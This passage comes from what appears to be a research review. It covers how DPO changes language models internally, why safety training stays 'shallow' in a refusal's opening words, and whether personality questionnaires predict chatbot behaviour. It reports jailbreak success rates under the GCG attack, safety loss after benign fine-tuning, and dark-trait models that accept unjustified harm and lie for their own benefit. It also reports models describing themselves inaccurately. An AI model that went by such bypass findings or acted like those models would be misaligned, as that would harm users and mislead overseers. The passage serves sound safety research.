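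The toxic neurons accounted for about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, and very little in Llama and Gemma. When Yang and colleagues counted only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, the share fell to 0.4% in Gemma.

Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation throughout the network. The average shift ranged from 0.7% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity as measured by the probe, and the rest shifted the other way. The neurons that reduced it fall into four groups, based on the direction of v and the sign of the activation.

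| Direction of v | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards abuse | Positive | Falls | Weaker push towards abuse |
| Towards abuse | Negative | Becomes more negative | Stronger push away from abuse |
| Away from abuse | Positive | Rises | Stronger push away from abuse |
| Away from abuse | Negative | Moves towards zero | Weaker push towards abuse |

Patching all four groups came close to DPO's toxicity score in Llama and Gemma and beat it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues think patching can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved the wrong way. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is widespread, but weaker evidence that the network contains four distinct mechanisms, because the groups cover every possible combination of direction and sign and include only neurons that had already moved in the helpful direction.

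Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity in a second experiment that used no information from a tuned model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the original models by 1%, up or down depending on the neuron's direction and sign. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models and raised perplexity less, but the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real ones.

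The analysis depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, a neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another, and the neurons no longer fit the four groups.

### Why English pairs work in other languages

Li, Yong and Bach examined mGPT, the smallest of their multilingual models, to find out why training on English preference pairs had reduced toxic output in 17 languages. From the model's 196,608 neurons, they selected the 100 whose value vectors (v) were most similar to their English probe, then kept the 36 that were active on English prompts that provoke abuse.

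Many of the 36 neurons make words for the same idea more likely in several languages. One does this for words about sex in English, Russian, German and Spanish. Toxic prompts in other languages also activated these neurons, and after DPO on English pairs, the activations fell in all 17 languages. When Li, Yong and Bach manually lowered the activations in the original model, average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Separate training on Spanish or Korean insults was therefore unnecessary, because the model already processed them with the same neurons as English ones.

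The experiment shows that these 36 neurons can control toxicity, but not that DPO works mainly through them. The researchers chose how far to lower the activations, whereas Yang and colleagues set activations to the levels DPO had produced and found a much smaller effect. Nobody appears to have run that test on mGPT. The widespread shifts could also carry over between languages if similar sentences in different languages produce similar internal states in the model. The correlation between this similarity and the drop in toxicity supports that explanation, and Li, Yong and Bach found a similar pattern in Llama2-7B and the larger BLOOM model.

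### Refusals that depend on their opening words

DPO's effect can also be uneven across the words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama and Gemma chatbots with the base models they were built from. They gave each pair the same harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow alignment.

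Refusals are formulaic, and the first few words of a reply can largely determine whether it is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", because a refusal is the natural way to continue that opening. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect just by making such an opening likely.

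The DPO loss does not discourage this shortcut, because it uses only a reply's total log-probability. In the earlier worked example, the log-probability of the hostile reply fell by 20. The loss would be the same whether the first token accounted for the whole fall or 40 tokens accounted for 0.5 each. In the first case, the model would almost never begin the hostile reply, but if it did, it would be as likely as before to finish it.

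The training data seldom correct this. People who write example replies don't start helping with a burglary and then refuse, and a chatbot that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening it could learn to recover from.

Meta trained the Llama 2 chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about DPO. The DPO loss permits the same shortcut, but how much a DPO-trained chatbot relies on it depends on the training pairs.

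### Why training concentrates on early words

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (June 2026) proposed an explanation that covers both DPO and supervised fine-tuning in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A reply usually becomes easier to predict as it goes on, since few words fit after "I'm sorry, but I can't help". They assume that, beyond some point in the reply, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is very small.

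Predictions this certain are hard to change. If there were only two possible tokens, the sensitivity of a token's probability p to a small change in the network's final scores would be p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99. For a full vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues prove that the overall sensitivity is below √(2ε). The DPO gradient sums contributions from every token in both replies. The nearly certain tokens contribute little, so the early ones contribute most of the gradient. After a small training step, the late tokens are still nearly certain, so the next gradient is also concentrated at the start, and the same argument applies to each later step of the training run.

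The proof also assumes that certain derivatives stay within fixed limits and that the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is small. The last assumption accounts for part of the result, because a model whose parameters barely move will not change much anywhere. The proof assumes that the early tokens do change enough to produce refusals. It therefore supports the claim that late tokens stay much the same, but does not show that realistic training meets both conditions at once.

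The assumption of near-certainty is harder to defend. Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities in two Llama base models, using 256 requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, ε is 0.5 and the limit √(2ε) is 1, which rules out nothing. They call this result a "soft" version of their assumption, arguing that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many words could express the same thing. An average of 0.5 could also combine many nearly certain words with a few open choices. The tendency they describe is probably real, especially for stock refusals, but their argument cannot predict its strength.

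*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Early words influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signals from many positions, while a late word contributes little beyond its own prediction. The argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

### Training beyond the opening

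One remedy is to add the missing examples to the training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The fine-tuned model then differed from the base model much further into harmful replies. The GCG attack, which adds a computer-generated string to a request, succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. General usefulness fell slightly, as the chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

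Lyu and colleagues argue that such training helps but is incomplete, because a reply can go wrong at any point. For each example, their method compares 32 positions in a refusal, finds the one where the chatbot would have most trouble recovering from a harmful turn, and trains the chatbot to return to the refusal from there. On 200 harmful requests, this reduced GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%, but that rate doesn't measure whether the chatbot also refuses harmless requests. They present the method as a first attempt. Both remedies use supervised fine-tuning, so neither shows that DPO alone can produce deeper changes.

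*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a chatbot that writes an assessment of the conversation and a decision before its reply. Training this chatbot changes its predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, instead of only in the first few words. The difference from the untrained model gradually disappears after the decision. Safety still depends heavily on an early part of the output, but that part now includes a judgement about the conversation rather than just a stock phrase.

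With DPO, it might help to use chosen and rejected replies that share an opening. The log-probabilities of the shared words cancel in the loss, so the preference signal comes only from the words after the replies diverge. For example, a developer could write two replies to the sleepless user that both begin "I'm so sorry you're going through this", with only one going on to belittle her friends. Training would then have to act on the manipulative part. However, such similar replies could increase likelihood displacement, so this idea would need testing.

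### How long the effect lasts

Experiments have confirmed that behaviour suppressed by safety training can return. Yang and colleagues suggest that preserving a model's language ability may require widespread, shallow shifts, which leave its harmful capabilities only "thinly masked".

Fine-tuning can make a chatbot less safe even when nobody intends to misuse it. Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for their own tasks, and Qi and colleagues tested how harmless training of this kind affects safety. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on mathematics problems raised it to 3.3%. The Gemma chatbot's rate barely changed after training on any of these tasks, so the loss of safety is not inevitable.

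Qi and colleagues then used a fine-tuning loss that limits how far predictions for the first five tokens can drift from the original chatbot's. The loss uses the log-ratio from DPO but varies beta by token position, with 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. With this loss, the rate of harmful answers after the summarising task was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Performance fell more in mathematics, where Llama solved 37.4% of problems instead of 41.7%.

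The success of such a light constraint is further evidence that Llama's refusals depend on their opening words. It is also a reason for developers to repeat safety tests after any further training, even on harmless data. Qi and colleagues measured only harmful answers to dangerous requests, so their results don't show how well DPO's effect on tone survives such training.

### Larger chatbots and manipulation

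The neuron studies used base models with 355 million to 8 billion parameters, and the studies of shallow alignment used chatbots with at most 9 billion. The share of DPO's effect explained by toxic neurons varies tenfold among Yang and colleagues' four models, so extrapolating any of these figures to a large commercial chatbot would be unwise. The more general finding, that DPO makes small changes in many places, held in all four models and is more likely to apply to such a chatbot.

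Manipulation is a harder problem because the probes largely detect vocabulary. Yang and colleagues replaced their probe with a vector built from ten words by subtracting the average vector for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average for five obscenities. Adjusting activations along this vector reduced toxicity by about as much as DPO did. No comparable word list exists for manipulation, and "friend" would be as likely to appear in a manipulative reply as in a kind one.

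Some studies have looked for vectors in a chatbot's internal state that represent how it relates to its user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a vector trained with a loss derived from DPO, using pairs of replies in which one is relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. Adding the vector to a model's internal state makes the model more relationship-seeking, and this works best in the middle layers. *Dual Optimal* (2026) reports vectors for two personas, "peer" and "dignity", in chatbots tuned with a variant of DPO, but offers them only as a "potential" explanation of how the tuning works.

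These results suggest that a model's social manner, like its use of swear words, can correspond to a direction in its internal state. But they come from adding vectors while a model is running, so they don't show what DPO would change if the preference pairs targeted manipulation. Because the same warm sentence can comfort one user and isolate another, researchers studying that would need a probe trained on whole conversations labelled as manipulative or not.

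## Experiments scored by personality questionnaires

Li and colleagues gave chatbots personality questionnaires written for people, to look for manipulation without relying on vocabulary. They then used DPO to improve one chatbot's answers, and its scores for manipulativeness, self-importance and callousness fell sharply. The experiment targets psychological toxicity, which polite wording can hide. But the scores are based on a chatbot agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so they matter only if those answers are related to how it treats its users.

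### Two questionnaires written for people

The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) contains 27 statements, nine for each of three traits. Machiavellianism is a manipulative attitude, narcissism is excessive self-love, and psychopathy is a lack of empathy. Respondents rate each statement, such as "most people can be manipulated" for Machiavellianism, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the score for a trait is the average over its nine statements. Five statements are scored in reverse, as 6 minus the rating, so fully agreeing with "I am an average person" adds a 1 to the narcissism average. In people, high scores tend to accompany bullying, cheating and crime.

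The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements on the same scale, such as "starts quarrels with others" and "worries a lot". It measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Li and colleagues concentrate on agreeableness and neuroticism, because low agreeableness in people is associated with hostility and aggression, and high neuroticism is associated with depression and suicidal thoughts. They count high agreeableness and low neuroticism as favourable.

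### How five models answered

The order of the answer options can influence which one a language model picks. Li and colleagues therefore presented every statement with the five options in all 120 possible orders and collected three answers for each order, which makes 360 answers per statement and 9,720 per model for the SD-3 alone. They also asked the model to explain its choice. A rule-based program then extracted the chosen option, and it counted an answer that merely repeated the statement as agreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to avoid expressing preferences, so their prompts began with an instruction that they were taking a test and had to answer.

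GPT-3 was the only one of the five models without safety training. The human averages for the SD-3 come from ten studies with 7,863 participants, and those for the BFI come from about 3.4 million people in the United States. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated score for picking options at random.

| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
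|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.87 | 2.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 | 4.03 | 2.91 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 | 4.44 | 2.32 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 | 3.70 | 2.83 |
| Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 | 3.78 | 2.90 |
| Random answers | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

All four safety-trained models scored above both GPT-3 and the human average on Machiavellianism and narcissism. They scored below GPT-3 on psychopathy, where GPT-4 was also below the human average. On the BFI, GPT-4 came close to what Li and colleagues call a "role model" of an ideal person. Li and colleagues conclude that training against toxic wording does not necessarily improve a model's personality, and that the BFI misses the darker traits because its statements use mostly positive language.

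The random row weakens part of this conclusion. GPT-3's SD-3 scores are all within 0.13 of 3.00, so it may have answered almost at random, or often picked the first option listed, which also averages 3.00 over all 120 orders. People score just under 3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism and close to 2 on psychopathy, so a model with no tendencies would exceed the human average on all three traits. The safety-trained models did lean towards agreeing with the Machiavellian and narcissistic statements, but we can learn little about how safety training affects personality by comparing them with GPT-3, because GPT-3's answers showed hardly any personality.

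The statements also fit chatbots poorly. Several items on the Machiavellianism scale, such as "It's not wise to tell your secrets", resemble ordinary prudence. Llama slightly agreed that you must get important people on your side, saying their support can be crucial, which is conventional career advice. Other statements concern casual sex or trouble with the law. A chatbot that truthfully agrees it has never been in trouble with the law lowers its psychopathy score without showing any empathy.

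Newer models seem to answer differently. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave the SD-3 to seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Before any further training, these averaged 2.73 on Machiavellianism, 2.65 on narcissism and 2.16 on psychopathy. The first two figures are below the human averages that Li and colleagues used, and the third is about the same. The change may be partly due to the prompts, since these models replied with a number instead of choosing a phrase and explaining it. Still, the claim that safety-trained chatbots score darker than people shouldn't be extended to newer models without testing them.

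Li and colleagues also gave the four OpenAI models two well-being questionnaires, which ask respondents whether they are satisfied with their lives and find them meaningful. Scores rose with each generation. On the Flourishing Scale, which runs from 8 to 56, GPT-3 scored 21.3 and GPT-4 scored 51.7, which counts as highly satisfied in a person. GPT-3's score was well below the neutral score of 32, so it wasn't picking answers at random on every questionnaire. A chatbot has no life circumstances to be satisfied with, so these scores probably indicate that later models describe themselves more cheerfully.

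### Training Llama on favourable answers

For the DPO experiment, Li and colleagues reused their BFI answers from all five models. The chosen replies in their 4,318 pairs came from profiles with higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism than the human average. Only InstructGPT and GPT-4 met both conditions on their overall averages, though the researchers may have applied the rule to individual runs.

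To write each rejected reply, GPT-3.5 reversed the chosen answer and made up a reason for the new one. In an invented example for the statement "is sometimes rude to others", the chosen reply could be "Disagree. I try to treat everyone with respect", and the rejected one "Agree. Some people need to hear things bluntly". The researchers trained Llama-2-chat-7B on these pairs with LoRA, then tested it on the SD-3, which was not used in training. They left the OpenAI models untuned because of the cost.

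| Trait | Before DPO | After DPO | Fall | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 3.31 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 2.96 |
| Narcissism | 3.36 | 2.52 | 0.84 | 2.97 |
| Psychopathy | 2.69 | 1.93 | 0.76 | 2.09 |

On all three traits, Llama scored above the human average before DPO and below it afterwards. Its final score was 0.80 below the average for Machiavellianism, the largest gap, but only 0.16 below for psychopathy. Before DPO, Llama agreed with the statement "People who mess with me always regret it" and wrote that it might seek revenge. After DPO, it disagreed and wrote that harming others is never an acceptable solution.

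The tuned model scores almost a point lower on Machiavellianism than any of the five models whose answers the researchers used, so copying those models' overall profile could not have produced this result. The DPO loss may have contributed, since it sets no target for the gap between chosen and rejected replies.

Li and colleagues published the work at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2024. The published abstract still includes the claim that DPO "could effectively reduce the psychological toxicity of the model". The February 2024 preprint has some errors. The captions of the two DPO tables name a different model, FLAN-T5-Large. They look like remnants of an earlier draft, because the "before" scores exactly match Llama's in the first set of tests. GPT-4's life-satisfaction score is 29.71 in the text but 27.02 in the table. The text also ranks Llama as the worst of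 the five models on every SD-3 trait, but InstructGPT scored higher on two of them and GPT-3 on the third. These errors don't undermine the DPO result, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment independently.

### A possible change in the habit of agreeing

In both training and testing, Llama read a statement, chose how much it agreed and gave a reason. Training could therefore have changed how Llama fills in questionnaires without changing how it talks to people. In the simplest case, it would have become more likely to disagree with any statement.

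*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models showed the opposite tendency, often agreeing with statements that contradict each other. If Llama had this tendency before DPO and lost some of it afterwards, its SD-3 scores would fall, because agreement raises the score on 22 of the 27 statements.

The reversed statements provide a rough check on whether DPO lowered Llama's ratings regardless of content. If it lowered every rating by 1.15 points, that would account for the entire fall in Machiavellianism, which has no reversed statements. On the other two traits, the reversed statements would cancel part of the fall.

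| Trait | Statements where agreement raises the score | Reversed statements | Fall if only the habit changed | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 9 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Narcissism | 6 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Psychopathy | 7 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

For narcissism, for example, disagreeing more with the six ordinary statements lowers the average and disagreeing more with the three reversed ones raises it, which gives a net fall of a third of 1.15, or about 0.38. The actual fall was more than twice as large, so a general habit of disagreeing cannot explain the whole result. If the shift was equal for every statement, however, that habit could explain all of the fall in Machiavellianism, the trait closest to manipulation. Real shifts would vary between statements, so the calculation is only rough.

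The training data also give the model little reason to learn such a habit. Of the BFI's 17 statements on agreeableness and neuroticism, the favourable answer is "agree" for eight and "disagree" for nine. Li and colleagues do not report the figures that would settle most of the question: how many of the 4,318 chosen answers agreed and how many disagreed, and how the tuned model rated each SD-3 statement.

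Llama may instead have learned a subtler habit of giving whichever answer sounds more virtuous, which fits the results better. On the BFI, it would agree that it is helpful and disagree that it is rude. On the SD-3, it would reject manipulation, boasting and revenge, so all three scores would fall. Llama would then have learned to profess good values, but it might not have learned to act on them.

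Another unintended difference within the pairs is that GPT-3.5 wrote the explanation in every rejected reply, while the chosen replies came from other models' ordinary answers. DPO could therefore have trained Llama partly to avoid the way GPT-3.5 argues when it has to defend an answer. Avoiding that style would not obviously lower the SD-3 scores, but the possibility makes it harder to know what Llama learned.

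Li and colleagues trained one model once, with no comparison training. Fine-tuning another copy of Llama on the chosen answers alone would have shown whether the rejected ones were needed. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), both DPO and supervised fine-tuning shaped a model's Big Five scores better than prompting did, so a shift on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily require DPO. Training another copy with the chosen and rejected answers swapped would have separated the effect of the answers' content from that of the format.

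The experiment also did not test the chatbot in open conversation or check whether it remained useful. A chatbot could disagree with every manipulative statement on the SD-3 and still write the warm reply that steered the sleepless user away from her friends. Li and colleagues call for further tests of the improvement beyond the SD-3.

### Questionnaire scores and everyday replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' descriptions of themselves with the replies the models are likely to give. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families and had 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each completed the 44-statement BFI and a ten-statement version of it.

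To assess the replies, Song and colleagues used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, each with five ready-made answers. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each answer matched their own thinking. An answer was tagged with a trait if people with that trait tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to write the tagged answers and ranked the five traits by that likelihood. They compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaire, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

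The two questionnaires agreed well with each other, with an average correlation of 0.77. The reply probabilities agreed poorly with both the long questionnaire (0.26) and the short one (0.11). For individual models, the correlation between the long questionnaire and the replies ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Figures for single models are unreliable because there are only five traits to rank, but the averages show a clear gap between questionnaire results and replies. The same comparison with questionnaires about values instead of personality gave correlations of 0.74 between questionnaires and about 0.3 between questionnaires and replies.

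Song and colleagues used the human data to test whether the tagged answers measured something different from the questionnaires. People's questionnaire profiles helped predict which answers they would identify with, including for people left out of the original tagging. The connection between questionnaires and answers was much weaker for models.

The researchers trace part of the difference to the wording of the questionnaires. A statement such as "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" makes it obvious which trait is being tested, and models tend to give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote statements to make the trait less obvious, models answered statements about the same trait less consistently. The SD-3's statements make the trait being tested at least as obvious as the BFI's do, so this result supports the suspicion that Llama learned to give virtuous-sounding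 answers.

The study is a limited test of Li and colleagues' claim. It measures the probability of fixed answers, not the replies a model would write freely. It also compares the order of traits within a model at a single point in time. A questionnaire could rank those traits in the wrong order and still detect a change when training makes the model kinder.

### Questions written for chatbots

Questionnaires might fail because they measure human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new questions about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too often, adding disclaimers or giving in to the user. He gave each question 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Their answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models' self-descriptions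 were highly consistent between the two halves of the runs.

To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated how strongly each reply in a sample of 300 showed the five tendencies. He then checked whether models that described themselves as, say, more guarded also seemed more guarded to the raters.

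| Tendency | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Disagreement among the raters cannot explain this, because their ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the tendency. They also agreed moderately well with a panel of three model judges. People rated guardedness most reliably, yet the models' self-descriptions still didn't match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people found it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception,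 but its confidence interval also included zero.

The study also bears on the shared format in the DPO experiment. Besides direct statements, Contreras included short scenarios in which the model had to choose what it would do. The 25 models' rankings on statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same tendency, with an average correlation of −0.07. If changing the type of question can reorder the models, a result from one type is weak evidence about conversations.

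A questionnaire checked only against model judges may seem more valid than it would if checked against human raters. Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. The evidence for this difference is a single statistical test that only just reached significance.

These correlations compare different models. They show that a questionnaire is a poor way to choose the least guarded of 25 chatbots, but they do not directly show whether a before-and-after difference in one chatbot is meaningful. The five tendencies also do not include manipulation.

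Decisions in small scenarios show a similar mismatch. For ActTraitBench, Yang and colleagues wrote 11 situations in which a respondent chooses a number, such as how many points to give away, and explains the choice. They kept only situations in which people's decisions matched their Big Five answers to some degree. They then compared 14 models' decisions with their questionnaire answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and averaged the squared differences. The average was 0.445 for people, 0.849 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 1.541 for the largest version. The smallest Qwen3 averaged only 0.189, but mainly because all its scores stayed near the middle of the scale.

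Most of the models scored lower on neuroticism in their self-descriptions than in their decisions. For GLM-5, the gap was 2.31 points. Li and colleagues used low neuroticism as one of their two signs of a favourable answer, so their chosen replies may reflect a trait on which models' self-descriptions are especially unreliable.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a particular action rarely exceeds 0.20. Answers to questions about a specific intention correlate much more strongly with behaviour, at about 0.47. For example, someone who plans to go running on Saturday morning is more likely to do so than someone who merely considers herself energetic.

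The researchers tested whether the same is true of 11 models. They used one set of questions from the Big Five and another about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The tasks covered taking risks, giving in to a mistaken majority (a form of sycophancy), reporting confidence honestly, and associating social groups with stereotypes. The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions. For each task, they checked whether a model that expressed a stronger intention under one combination also acted on it more. Comparing a model with itself in this way is closer to a before-and-after test than comparing different chatbots is.

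| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When asked in the same conversation as the tasks, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 over the first three tasks. The Big Five questions predicted almost nothing, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 on those three tasks even for the better of the two traits tested per task. However, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers.

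Much of the link depended on the model seeing its earlier answers. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive overall correlation. The link largely held for honest confidence but disappeared for sycophancy. The models' stated intentions about sycophancy stayed fairly stable, but asking about sycophancy first changed how sycophantically they behaved under the same settings. Telling the models to play a character made their self-descriptions more stable between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

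Users who confide in a chatbot do so without a questionnaire in the conversation, so the results from separate conversations are the relevant ones. Sycophancy is also the task most closely related to psychological toxicity, since a sycophantic chatbot may well confirm a user's worst suspicions about her friends. Kocielnik and colleagues would probably expect little from the SD-3, whose questions are broad and were written for people. Asking the chatbot whether it encourages lonely users to contact their friends would be more promising, but a developer would still need to check the answer against separate conversations with such users.

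### Training models on dark-trait statements

The best evidence that training on questionnaires can affect more than questionnaire answers comes from deliberate attempts to make models worse. Lulla and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO to train models to answer like people with strong dark traits. They wanted to create "model organisms", meaning models with a known fault that researchers can study under controlled conditions.

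The training statements came from other questionnaires, and none appears in the SD-3. There were 36 for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's usage rules blocked 20 of the psychopathy statements, so its models were trained without them. Each answer was a single sentence strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing with the statement. The researchers reworded some statements so that half of the answers agreed and half disagreed, so the training did not favour agreeing or disagreeing in general.

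From each of seven original models, the researchers made a dark version for each of the three traits and one that combined all three. They also made light versions using the same statements with the opposite answers, a swap that Li and colleagues' experiment lacked. Because the dark and light versions were tuned on the same statements in the same format, any difference between them must come from the answers. The researchers tested each of the 56 tuned models five times.

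| Measure | Original models | Combined dark version | Machiavellian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (SD-3) | 2.73 | 3.99 | 4.22 |
| Narcissism (SD-3) | 2.65 | 3.76 | 3.60 |
| Psychopathy (SD-3) | 2.16 | 3.57 | 3.86 |
| Accepted harm with no good justification | 22.3% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
| Accepted harm that served a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| Self-serving lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

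The dark versions scored higher on all three SD-3 traits, including traits their training had not targeted. A greater tendency to agree with statements is unlikely to explain this. It would have raised Machiavellianism most, because that scale has no reversed statements, but psychopathy rose most in every dark version.

The last three rows matter more because they concern decisions. In the moral dilemmas, the model chose whether to carry out a harmful action. Some actions served a greater good, and others were wrong by any common standard. After training on 36 statements about manipulation, the models accepted more than half of these wrong actions. In the lying task, the model could increase its own payoff at another player's expense by sending that player a false message. The dark versions lied modestly more often, and the increase varied a good deal between models. When honesty would help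 the other player, the combined dark version was only slightly less honest than the original models.

Lulla and colleagues also claim that each dark version resembles people with the same trait. They had given the same tasks to 318 people, and lying was one predictor of narcissism. The narcissistic models lied most, an average of 1.62 times out of three. But the human results are too weak to support much of this claim. For people left out of the analysis, the statistical model predicted narcissism scores less accurately than guessing the average would have. The dark versions also behaved fairly similarly to one another. The safer conclusion is that training on dark answers made the models' decisions worse in general, rather than giving each model a distinct human personality.

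The light versions are the closest parallel to Li and colleagues' tuned Llama. They averaged 1.89 on the SD-3, compared with a stated 2.73 for the original models. The 2.73 is probably an error, because the three trait scores in the table average 2.51, but the light versions scored lower either way. The main text reports moral decisions and lies only for the dark versions. The results therefore make it more plausible, but do not show, that Li and colleagues' training changed Llama's conduct as well as its questionnaire answers. Light training may change conduct less than dark training does, because a chatbot that already refuses to help with harm has less room to improve than to get worse.

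The decisions in this study were also still close to a questionnaire, because the models answered each dilemma with a single choice and were not tested in conversation. Training on one-sentence answers had fitted the models to that format and made them worse at following ordinary instructions. A developer who tunes a chatbot on questionnaire answers would need to check for the same damage, since a chatbot that can only agree or disagree cannot help a user in distress.

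## Ratings of supportive replies by clinicians and lay readers

Questionnaires record how a chatbot describes itself, which is a poor guide to how its replies would affect somebody in distress. Several research groups have therefore used DPO to train models on replies to people seeking support, then had people or model judges assess the models' replies. The judges usually preferred the tuned models, but the evidence for improved empathy is stronger than the evidence for improved safety.

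### How the researchers chose the better replies

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) used expertise from social work and psychiatry to draw up seven criteria for a good reply to a counselling client. The four basic criteria are empathy, relevance, clarity and the avoidance of harmful content. The other three, drawn from counselling theory, are whether the reply helps clients explore their feelings, supports their autonomy and suits their readiness to change.

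The researchers collected 26,483 client messages and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Two replies could form a preference pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, has about 36,000 pairs.

GPT-4o chose the better reply in each pair using a standard set by professionals. Two psychotherapists checked 200 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 92% and 85% of cases, and with each other in 87%. These figures probably overstate how well GPT-4o handles difficult choices, because the dataset leaves out pairs with similar scores.

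Averaging the scores also lets other qualities outweigh safety. A reply that scores 2 for avoiding harm and 5 on everything else would average 4.6, while one that scores 5 for avoiding harm and 3 on everything else would average 3.3. The more harmful reply would then become the chosen one.

For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder within the past two years about their preferences, and 62.7% gave empathy the highest priority. The researchers turned 150 of the responses into personas, profiles of a patient's background, diagnosis and preferences, and OpenAI's GPT-5 played each one. The survey respondents did not rate any chatbot replies themselves.

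Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. For every post, 50 personas ranked the replies on each criterion, and the highest- and lowest-ranked replies formed a preference pair. The criteria were empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust, autonomy and safety. The researchers added safety as a clinical requirement because it was not among the preferences in the survey.

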